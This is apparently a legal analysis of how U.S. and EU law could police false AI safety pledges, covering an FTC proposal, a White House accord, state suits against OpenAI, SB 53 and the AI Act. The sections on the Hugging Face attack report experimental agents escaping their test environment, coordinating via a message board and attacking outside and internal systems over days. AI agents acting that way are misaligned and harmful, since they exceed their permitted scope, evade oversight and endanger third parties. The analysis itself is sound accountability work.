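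ICLE supports a uniform national policy and agrees that the FTC Act generally covers AI providers, but it wants substantial changes to the proposal. It found that major developers warn users about errors instead of promising accuracy, and it doubts that a state AI law would make it impossible to obey the federal one. Szóka and colleagues oppose the proposal's central theory. They compare AI developers to encyclopedia publishers, who promised accuracy and fairness for a century without FTC interference, and note that in 2004 Muris declined to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced". They argue that the agency cannot police a claim of objectivity without deciding what is objective, which the First Amendment forbids. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, complains that the proposal does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer.

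Comments on the statement closed on July 31, and it was still a proposal when DiResta wrote about it on August 19. Even a final version would be guidance, which a judge could disregard.

Most of the free speech objection doesn't apply to a specific safety pledge. The FTC would look at laboratory records to find out whether a developer ran a test, and would not have to judge any chatbot's answers. But Szóka and colleagues also argue that companies' stated aims are merely aspirational and that even express claims are not always presumed material. A developer could use both points to defend a vague pledge, such as a promise to work hard on safety.

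The proposal's reasoning could help in a case over a broken safety promise. If advertising a chatbot as helpful implies that it aims at accuracy, then advertising it as responsibly built might imply that the developer uses the safeguards described in its safety framework. Under the proposal, a company's motives for deceiving people are also irrelevant, so a developer could not excuse a false assurance by saying it wanted to prevent panic.

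The same reasoning could also complicate a safeguard. Suppose a developer trains its model to give deliberately vague answers to questions about making viruses more contagious. If a vague answer looks complete, the user doesn't learn that the model is withholding information, as they would from an open refusal. Under the proposal, the developer might have to disclose this practice prominently. A safety pledge could serve as that disclosure, which would give developers a new commercial reason to publish one and keep it accurate.

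A recent case suggests that the FTC is willing to pursue lies about how an AI product was built. It charged Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, with claiming to have developed the tool using blog posts and Wikipedia entries when it had trained the underlying model mainly on academic writing. A lie about safety testing would also be a lie about how a product was built, but Workado's claim made the tool seem more accurate than it was, so it obviously mattered to customers.

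### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed new voluntary commitments with President Trump. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to check them, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The text adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law over time.

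Trump called the accord "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it, and that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The first date has not yet passed.

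| Commitment | Deadline | What the FTC could check |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 | Whether the team exists, though the accord's dates don't settle its size or powers |
| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | Whether the company has signed a contract |
| Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | December 31, 2026 | Whether the company has published one |
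| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | January 31, 2027 | Whether the standards exist, though the company may have set them very low |
| Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027 | Very little, because the company promised only to aim for it |

These commitments are easier to check than most of those from 2023, but a company could keep all of them without making its models safer. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, criticizes the accord for letting developers define the scope of their own oversight.

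Missing a deadline would not by itself be deceptive. A company that sincerely meant to hire an auditor by December 31 but took until March could say so. It would be at greater legal risk if it told customers in January that it had met every commitment. The White House's announcement of the dates is not a company's advertisement, so the FTC would look for statements in which the company repeated the dates to customers, such as in a sales presentation or on a page about security.

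Ferguson is also a vice chair of the White House task force that agreed on the deadlines with the companies, so he would probably hear early if one of them fell behind. He has been publicly skeptical of the industry. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that in September he questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking exemptions from antitrust law. But suing a signatory would embarrass an administration that has praised the companies for policing themselves.

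A developer's most likely false statement may be about what an auditor has done. Suppose a developer signs a contract with an auditor on December 30, then tells a hospital group in February that independent experts have verified its safeguards, before the auditor has started work. The developer kept its promise to the White House by signing the contract, but it has lied to a customer. Hospitals plausibly care whether someone has checked a model they use with patients, so the FTC could presume that the claim was material and seek an order before anything went wrong.

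## State attorneys general and the suits against OpenAI

The FTC's leaders may not want to sue a company that has just signed the president's accord. State attorneys general don't answer to the president, and voters elect most of them, so a developer on good terms with the federal government can still face enforcement by many states.

At least eight states had already sued OpenAI when California did so on November 16, 2026 (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The earlier suits are mainly about ChatGPT's effects on its users, especially children, though Florida's complaint of June 1 also recounts OpenAI's promises about catastrophic risk. California's suit concerns a danger to people who may never have used ChatGPT.

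### What a state has to prove

A chatbot subscriber who sues under the UCL must show that she believed the pledge and lost money because of it, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not have to show either. Under the UCL's ban on fraudulent practices, the state wins if a practice is likely to deceive members of the public, even if it deceived no one and the company didn't intend it to.

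*People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022) shows how much it helps a state not to have to prove reliance. The company sold mesh implants for women with pelvic conditions, and its brochures and instructions left out serious complications that it knew about. California won at trial, and an appeals court upheld most of the judgment. The judges asked how the intended readers were likely to understand the materials, and the state did not have to prove that any particular doctor or patient had relied on them.

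Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act is even more favorable to private plaintiffs. In *Davis v. Powertel* (2000), customers complained that a phone company had sold them handsets without disclosing that the phones worked only with its own service. An appeals court held that the customers did not have to show reliance.

Both laws still require the deceptive statement to have an audience. The Florida Attorney General's complaint defines a deceptive practice as one likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, "to the consumer's detriment". The phrase goes back to a 1986 federal decision in an FTC case about land in Texas, and it serves much the same purpose as materiality. A father who lets his daughter use a chatbot because of a false assurance has acted to his detriment, but the nurse has not, because she never made a decision about the chatbot. In California, judges usually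 ask what a reasonable consumer, or a reasonable member of the group the company was addressing, would have understood, even though the law's phrase "members of the public" sounds as if it includes the nurse.

An attorney general can also demand documents before suing. The retired teacher needed evidence from leaked emails or former employees before a judge would let her see the developer's records. Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), about seven weeks before it sued. The state says OpenAI produced only public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

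### Florida's complaint

Florida sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally in a state court in rural Highlands County. The complaint's ten counts include unfair practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance, as well as deception and fraud. Florida disclaims any cause of action under federal law, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

A long section of the complaint covers promises about catastrophic risk. Besides the compute pledge, it alleges that Altman agreed to a condition on Microsoft's 2019 investment, under which OpenAI would help any project that reached artificial general intelligence first, even a competitor's. It alleges that the condition disappeared just before the deal closed and that Altman then denied it had ever existed. The complaint also describes how OpenAI dissolved a team that was supposed to prepare society for advanced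 AI.

The deception count is much narrower. It alleges that OpenAI falsely claimed that ChatGPT is safe, can carry out complex tasks, has human characteristics, and goes through adequate safety testing. It also alleges that the company failed to warn people of ChatGPT's dangers.

Only the claim about testing comes close to catastrophic risk. Like Michael Lines, Florida alleges that OpenAI cut months of testing to a week, in this case for GPT-4o, which it launched in 2024. The team that assesses catastrophic risks allegedly admitted later that the process had been "squeezed". According to the complaint, OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, required extensive evaluation, with outside auditors for high-risk systems. If OpenAI told customers that it followed the framework but skipped a test the framework required, Florida would have a specific false statement. But rushing a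 test is different from skipping it, and the word "adequate" comes from Florida, not OpenAI.

Florida also uses OpenAI's warnings about extinction to support its design-defect count. It argues that the company's own leaders believe ChatGPT's technology could wipe out humanity, and that this danger outweighs any benefit of the product. A developer's lawyers might conclude that speaking candidly about catastrophic risk increases the company's legal exposure.

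The fraud count alleges that Floridians relied on OpenAI's assurances when they decided whether to use ChatGPT, and that teenagers harmed themselves as a result. Florida could have avoided the burden of proving this. Proving it could bring damages, but the state would need evidence that people believed claims such as "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". That claim does not address biological weapons or escaped AI systems.

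However, Florida's statute defines the required link between deception and commerce broadly, covering advertising, offering or providing a service "by sale, rental, or otherwise". Florida alleges that people give money, valuable data, or both in exchange for ChatGPT. Its case would therefore cover free users, whom Proposition 64 seems to shut out of California's courts.

In October, OpenAI responded to the states' suits over ChatGPT by saying that it had built protections for children into the product and would keep improving it, Boone reports. No court appears to have ruled on Florida's claims.

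### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack. The models ran as agents, programs that pursue a task on their own, inside a research environment that was supposed to keep them off the public internet. They got out and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED, the models had instructions to hack but not "to leave the building". OpenAI said the models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material that would help them on the test (City & State PA, 2026).

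Hundreds of agents took part. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports, citing the complaint, that about 1,200 of them used a shared message board. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and stopped it without help. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. It announced the incident on July 21.

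Attorneys general from both parties reacted quickly. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of 15 states, which warned Altman in a letter that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and privacy laws. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) includes in its list of records anything relating to the company's public statements about the intrusion. Those statements matter because a misleading explanation after an incident can itself be a deception, as Boeing's assurances after the first 737 MAX crash were in the SEC's case.

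### The assurances that California calls misleading

California Attorney General Bonta sued both OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, and the business it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC. The complaint's introduction attributes two main assurances to them. One is that OpenAI ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The other is that its safeguards included robust monitoring and test environments strong enough to stop a model from breaking out and doing damage. The state calls these statements misleading "to both OpenAI's customers and the public".

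These are the state's paraphrases, and the case may depend on whether OpenAI's own words were as definite. The state's best evidence may come from the weeks before the attack, when it alleges OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's computers. If nobody acted on those signs, OpenAI could hardly claim that its oversight was constant.

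The complaint also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted, and the state says the company refused to give details of every incident. Some incidents were clearly serious. According to the complaint, agents reached foreign government databases of health information and, in another attack, gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

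OpenAI could argue that none of this affected what it sold. According to the complaint itself, OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases and leaves them off, or removes them, during experiments. Subscribers got the safer version, and few people choose a chatbot for how well its developer contains internal experiments. The state could answer by pointing to the attack on OpenAI's own systems, since a hospital that entrusts patient records to OpenAI has an obvious reason to care whether experimental agents can take over the company's computers. *Kasky v. Nike* also helps the state, because Nike's statements were about its suppliers' factories rather than its shoes.

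The role of SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risk, is less clear. The complaint's caption cites only the UCL and a public nuisance statute, and the state does not need SB 53 to prove deception. SB 53 could still matter, because the UCL bans "unlawful" practices and so lets the state base a claim on violations of other laws. The allegation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" could support such a claim if SB 53 required OpenAI to follow those policies. But news reports of the suit describe only unfair competition and nuisance, and KQED reported in a headline that the attack had slipped past the state's AI law.

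OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. On the day of the suit, OpenAI also announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026).

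OpenAI's objection that it is being singled out is a weak defense to the deception claim, because a false statement about monitoring is still false if competitors monitor just as badly. The objection could be stronger against the nuisance claim, where a judge must decide whether OpenAI acted unreasonably and may consider what other careful developers do.

Bonta wrote in his newsletter on November 22 that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No ruling in the case seems to have been published yet.

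| | Florida, June 1, 2026 | California, November 16, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman | OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC |
| Main danger | ChatGPT's effects on users and their victims | Experimental agents that escape from testing |
| Statements at issue | ChatGPT is safe, capable and adequately tested | OpenAI monitors and contains the models it tests |
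| Who was misled | Florida consumers | Customers and the public |
| Does the state allege reliance? | Yes, in the fraud count | The UCL does not require it |
| Public nuisance claim | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10,000 per willful violation | $2,500 per UCL violation |

### Public nuisance

At his press conference, Bonta stated the rule "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The rule is about conduct, and public nuisance law fits it better than deception law does.

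A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as a road, clean water or public safety. The state can prove one without showing that a company made a false statement or that anyone bought its product. A factory that poisons a river creates a nuisance even if it discloses the pollution, and the law protects the people downstream whether or not they are customers. Under California's Civil Code, a nuisance is public if it affects a considerable number of people at once, and authorized officials can sue to end it. A private person can sue only if the nuisance harmed her in some special way. The nurse can't show that, but the attorney general can sue on behalf of everyone in her position.

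Nuisance law can also take danger into account. In *Myers v. Malcolm* (1844), a New York court treated a large quantity of gunpowder in a flimsy wooden building as a public nuisance because it endangered people living nearby. California is making a similar argument about the place where OpenAI kept its agents. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) adds that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments.

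Many judges worry about how far this reasoning could go. In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million for its part in the opioid epidemic, ruling that its marketing had created a public nuisance. The state's supreme court threw out the judgment in 2021. It held that nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of lawful products, partly because the company could not control what people did with its pills after selling them. The court feared that a broader rule would expose manufacturers to almost unlimited liability.

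California's courts have been more receptive. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, knowing it was dangerous. The court limited the ruling to houses built before 1951, and the companies settled for $305 million. The state had to show that the companies actively promoted a use they knew to be hazardous; selling the paint or failing to warn about it was not enough. A company's statements can therefore matter in a nuisance case as part of how it caused the harm, even though nobody has to prove that a buyer believed them.

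The Oklahoma objection applies directly to Florida's nuisance claim, which would hold OpenAI responsible for what people did after using a product it had released. The objection has much less force against California's claim, because OpenAI had not sold the experimental agents to anyone. It was running them in its own research, and no customer's decision came between the company and the attack. In this respect California's case is closer to a chemical leak than to opioids or paint.

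California has difficulty showing an injury to the public, because Hugging Face is a private company that can sue for its own losses. The state therefore points to possible future harm to power grids, hospitals, emergency systems and banks. The complaint's introduction doesn't describe any blackout or death. OpenAI raised a similar objection to Tamlyn Hunt's nuisance claim in Hawaii. Bonta is better placed than Hunt, because he doesn't need to show a personal injury and because agents have already broken into other people's systems. Expert witnesses will probably have to explain how relevant those break-ins are to the risk to a hospital.

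Another objection is that a nuisance suit turns a judge into a regulator. No statute specifies how secure a test environment must be, so a San Francisco judge would have to decide, and OpenAI could fairly complain that it had no warning of the standard. Barmann notes that Congress has not passed a pending comprehensive AI bill, although OpenAI and Anthropic support it. OpenAI might argue that judges should wait for the bill, while Bonta might argue that the delay is a reason for them to act now.

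The practical advantage of a nuisance claim is its remedy. An order against deception might only make OpenAI rewrite a web page, but an order to abate a nuisance addresses the danger itself, so it could require human supervision of risky tests or a pause whenever monitoring fails. The order would have to be that specific, since an appeals court rejected the FTC's order against LabMD for being too vague.

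### How to count violations

The FTC can usually collect a penalty for deception only after a company violates an existing order. California and Florida can seek penalties for a first violation. The size of the penalty depends mostly on what counts as one violation.

In the Johnson & Johnson case, the trial judge counted each time the company circulated a deceptive message, including each copy of a brochure. He found 275,195 violations of the UCL and the state's false advertising law combined. The same brochure could count under both laws because their penalties add up. At $1,250 per violation, half the maximum, the total was about $344 million. The appeals court reduced it to $302 million, removing about $42 million for conversations between salespeople and doctors because the state had not shown what the salespeople said.

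In *People v. Overstock.com* (2017), the trial judge counted an online retailer's violations by day rather than by customer. The retailer had exaggerated its discounts, and an appeals court upheld penalties of about $6.8 million.

California's complaint cites only the UCL in its caption, so the maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation. The figures for days and readers below are assumptions.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty | At half the maximum |
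|---|---|---|---|
| Each loss-of-control incident | 80 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Each day a false page was online, for a year | 365 | $912,500 | $456,250 |
| Each Californian who read the page | 100,000 | $250 million | $125 million |

If the state could penalize only the incidents, OpenAI could easily afford the maximum penalty. The false assurance would bring the state far more in penalties because so many people may have read it. This gives an attorney general a strong financial reason to plead deception even when the real complaint is about dangerous conduct. A developer could also pay more in penalties for a false but popular page about its safeguards than for an equally false technical report that 300 people opened.

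Florida's maximum is four times as high, at $10,000 per willful violation. A violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so the state does not have to prove a deliberate lie. With the same 100,000 readers, the maximum would be $1 billion. Florida says ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, and if each of two million users counted as one violation, the maximum would be $20 billion.

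A judge is unlikely to impose a penalty that high. California's statute requires judges to consider the seriousness of the misconduct, how long it lasted, whether it was willful, and how much the defendant can afford. The Constitution's ban on excessive fines also limits the penalty. In the Johnson & Johnson case, the final penalty was less than 0.5% of the company's net worth.

Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from its allegedly dangerous practices. That could be a large sum if the state can connect those practices to the products OpenAI sells, but an experimental model that has not been sold has earned no profits. Barmann reports that the state is also seeking damages, but the caption lists abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and "other equitable relief", and the UCL does not provide for damages. The penalties would go to the government, not to Hugging Face or anyone else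 the agents put at risk.

### The October 2025 agreements

OpenAI began as a charity, which gives the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it incorporated, authority separate from consumer protection. If money given to a named school goes elsewhere, the school can complain, but a gift for the benefit of humanity has no specific beneficiary who can do so. The law therefore relies on the attorney general to protect the gift.

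Before OpenAI restructured, its critics urged Bonta to use this power. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* asked him to halt the restructuring and have the charity's assets go to independent nonprofits. It argued that protecting those assets would also protect the public from AI's dangers.

In October 2025, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, let the restructuring go ahead in return for commitments from OpenAI. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the business's board. On questions of safety and security, the business's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits. A safety and security committee of the nonprofit's board oversees the company's safety practices and can require changes, including halting the release of a model. OpenAI also promised to keep talking to both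 offices and to notify them of major changes in its governance. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarizing a report in Politico, calls Bonta's agreement binding.

Whether OpenAI has broken these safety pledges does not depend on whether they affected a buyer's decision. If OpenAI abolished the committee, Bonta could go to court without finding a customer who had read the agreement or an investor whose shares had fallen, because OpenAI made the promise to him in exchange for something it wanted. The commitments that developers made at the White House were not part of such an exchange.

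The weakness is that the agreements mostly set out who will make decisions about safety and what those people must consider. OpenAI did not promise that the decisions would be good. The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack came from models that OpenAI had not released. The committee's general authority over safety practices does seem to cover internal testing, but a committee that carefully reviewed the test environment and wrongly approved it would probably still have complied with the agreements.

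That may be why Bonta's suit relies on the UCL and nuisance law, at least in its caption. Those laws also allow penalties, which a broken agreement might not. Undoing the restructuring would be drastic, because so many investors have since put money into the new company, and a judge would probably prefer to order OpenAI to keep its agreement.

The two attorneys general are also the only ones who can enforce the agreements. The nurse can write to them, as OpenAI's critics did over its contract with Cerebras, but she probably couldn't make them act, and their successors may care less. An attorney general who wanted to enforce the agreements could start with the committee's minutes from the months before July 2026, which should show whether the committee had ever examined the environment the agents escaped from.

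## Laws against false statements about catastrophic risk

If a company's lie endangers someone who has never used a chatbot, consumer and securities laws protect her only when the lie also matters to a customer or an investor. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful AI models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state does not have to show that anyone bought something because of the statement.

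### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The deaths in the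 ChatGPT suits fall outside the definition because each incident involved one or two people.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and "comply with" it. The framework has to cover ten topics, including how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, and manages the risks of models it uses only internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a company that wrote "we decide case by case whether to consult outsiders" would arguably have covered outside evaluators. The company can also change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

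The law bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither rule applies if the developer spoke in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. Both conditions must be met, so an executive who sincerely but carelessly repeated an outdated claim about testing would not be protected. This standard is stricter than fraud law but more lenient than the FTC's test, under which an honest mistake is no defense.

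The exception covers only statements, so a large developer that fails to follow its framework can face a penalty even if it honestly misunderstood what the framework required.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller one that lied would break the law without facing this penalty. Employees responsible for dealing with the risk of serious safety incidents can sue if the company retaliates against them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation.

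Amendments weakened the bill. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they added the good-faith exception, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, and narrowed some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. The last change helps explain why the attack on Hugging Face may not have been reportable. A developer must report a loss of control to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but it excludes tests designed to elicit that behavior and requires evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI's hacking test fits this category.

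### What "materially" means without a purchase

SB 53 does not define "materially". If a judge used the meaning from consumer law, a developer could again defend a lie about biological weapons by showing that its subscribers cared only about price and speed. That would make little sense in a statute meant to give "the government and the public" accurate information.

Laws against lying to officials offer another definition of "material." In *Kungys v. United States* (1988), a case about a man accused of lying to immigration authorities, the Supreme Court asked whether a false statement had a natural tendency to influence the decision of the officials it was addressed to. This test could work for the summaries of internal risks that large developers must send to the Office of Emergency Services. It works less well for a blog post, which may not be addressed to officials making any decision,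 since SB 53 does not require the state's permission to release a model.

A better test would be whether the truth would significantly change a reasonable reader's view of how large the risk is or how well the developer controls it. This resembles the "total mix" test for investors, but the reader is a member of the public or a policymaker. The proposed test fits the wording of the ban, which concerns risk and its management, and the legislature told judges to interpret the act liberally.

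Suppose a developer says it ran 40 safety tests on a model when it really ran 39. The error is immaterial if the missing test duplicated another. But if it was the only test of whether the model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, the error is material, even if no customer would have left because of it. No court appears to have decided yet which definition applies.

### About ten minutes of revenue

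OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. A single maximum penalty is about 0.002% of that.

SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If a false page stayed online for a year, the maximum penalty would be $1 million if the page counted as one violation, or $365 million, about 0.7% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, if each day counted separately. Under the UCL, the maximum for a page that 100,000 Californians had read could be $250 million, so the older law may be the bigger financial threat.

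The attorney general could also use SB 53 and the UCL together. SB 53 mentions injunctions only in its whistleblower protections, but a developer that broke its framework would also violate the UCL's ban on unlawful practices. A judge could therefore order the developer to run a test it had promised, which would help the nurse more than a corrected web page. But the order might not help her for long, because the developer could publish a new framework without the test.

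### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about a month after it took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, the company said it was treating the model as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, a first for any of its models. It had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule it out.

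The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

The disagreement is about a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lists risks in one column and safeguards in another. For models rated High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment, meaning a model that works against its developer's intentions, for "large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. According to the risk column, however, such a model could get around OpenAI's monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human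 direction. OpenAI argued that the safeguards were necessary only for a model with both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have long-range autonomy.

OpenAI's reading has some basis. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so it is reasonable to look at the risk column to see what each safeguard is for. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary from 2025, took the table to mean that a High rating triggers the misalignment safeguards, but added "probably".

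Still, the Midas Project has the stronger argument. OpenAI put a condition in the description of the risk but left it out of the requirement. A second table in the framework covers long-range autonomy, and its entry calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is rated High in any of the main categories. OpenAI could answer that the entry is only a "potential response" and assumes that the model has long-range autonomy. Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another AI safety writer, both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

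Even on OpenAI's reading, it is hard to know whether the company complied. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests. It also reported that US government testers had seen the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. That report makes the missing measurement more important, although working for a long time is not the same as planning and carrying out a major cyberattack alone. OpenAI did monitor its internal use of the model, but it admitted that this monitoring took place after the fact and would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report.

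These admissions make it harder to accuse OpenAI of lying. The system card's introduction says that the High rating activated "the associated safeguards", which might mislead a reader who stopped there, but a later section describes the gap. OpenAI could also argue that its reading was sincere and reasonable. That argument could defeat a claim over its statements, but not a claim that it had failed to follow its framework, because the good-faith exception does not apply to that duty.

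OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by adding "if the model also has long-range autonomy" to the safeguards column before the release and explaining why. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

The California attorney general's office told her it could not confirm or deny an investigation. It does not appear to have taken any public action over GPT-5.3-Codex since then. In August it announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. The caption of its November suit does not cite SB 53.

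The attack revived the complaint because the models involved had operated for days without direction. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Johnston asking "where are the safeguards now". He and others also argued that the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston conceded that the attack might not have shown that. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the threshold.

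Since January, SB 53 has required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under the act. Nolan's July article describes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as voluntary, but that is accurate only for its contents, which OpenAI chose.

### Could a watchdog sue?

The Midas Project cannot sue for penalties under SB 53, because the law reserves them for the attorney general. It might have a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), because SB 53 does not limit remedies under existing law. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers base a UCL claim on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed the provision that let them sue under it.

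The group would still have to show that it had lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the same court held that a doctors' association could meet this requirement by diverting staff time to fight an insurer's policy. The work must respond to a threat to the organization's mission and can't just be preparation for a lawsuit. A watchdog that had moved two employees from other projects to warn the public about an untested model would have a plausible argument. The association sued over a policy it said was unlawful, not over a lie it had believed, and a claim that a developer broke its own framework could take the same form.

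In November, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups sued five developers. They ask for an injunction under the UCL and allege that the developers have "no realistic plan" to prevent continued harm. If a judge lets the case proceed, a watchdog will have a way to sue that does not depend on the attorney general. There does not seem to be a ruling yet.

### New York's RAISE Act

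New York's legislature amended the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2026 to follow California's SB 53 closely. The amended act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and will prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state's attorney general will be able to sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million (about half an hour of OpenAI's revenue) for later ones.

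Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. A specialized office might notice a discrepancy like the one in OpenAI's table without waiting for a watchdog to complain. But nobody can enforce the act until it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### European law

The European Union has separate rules on broken promises to consumers and on the risks of powerful AI models. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which covers the promises, breaking a commitment in a code of conduct can be a misleading practice. This applies if the company has agreed to follow the code and tells customers so, and if the commitment is "firm and is capable of being verified" rather than aspirational.

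This standard is useful for safety pledges. "We will publish a safety framework by February" meets it because it is firm and easy to check, but "we will put safety first" does not. The broken commitment must also be likely to make an average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. The nurse is again not covered unless the lie would have influenced a customer.

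The directive makes an exception to the consumer test by prohibiting a company from falsely claiming to have signed a code of conduct, whether or not customers care. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so a false claim to have signed it would probably be illegal in itself. A false claim to be following it would be illegal only if it met the consumer test. A company's own safety framework may not be a code of conduct, but the directive's general rule against misleading practices, which applies the same test, covers false claims about a company's commitments.

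European consumer organizations can have an advantage over American ones. If a national government has designated them for the purpose, they can ask a court to stop a misleading practice without proving that any consumer lost money or that the company was at fault.

The AI Act is much closer to what the nurse needs. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious threats to public health and safety. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer can violate these duties even if it promised nothing, and nobody has to show that a consumer would have acted differently. Following the code of practice, which calls for a safety framework, is one way to comply, but developers that haven't signed it still have to meet the duties.

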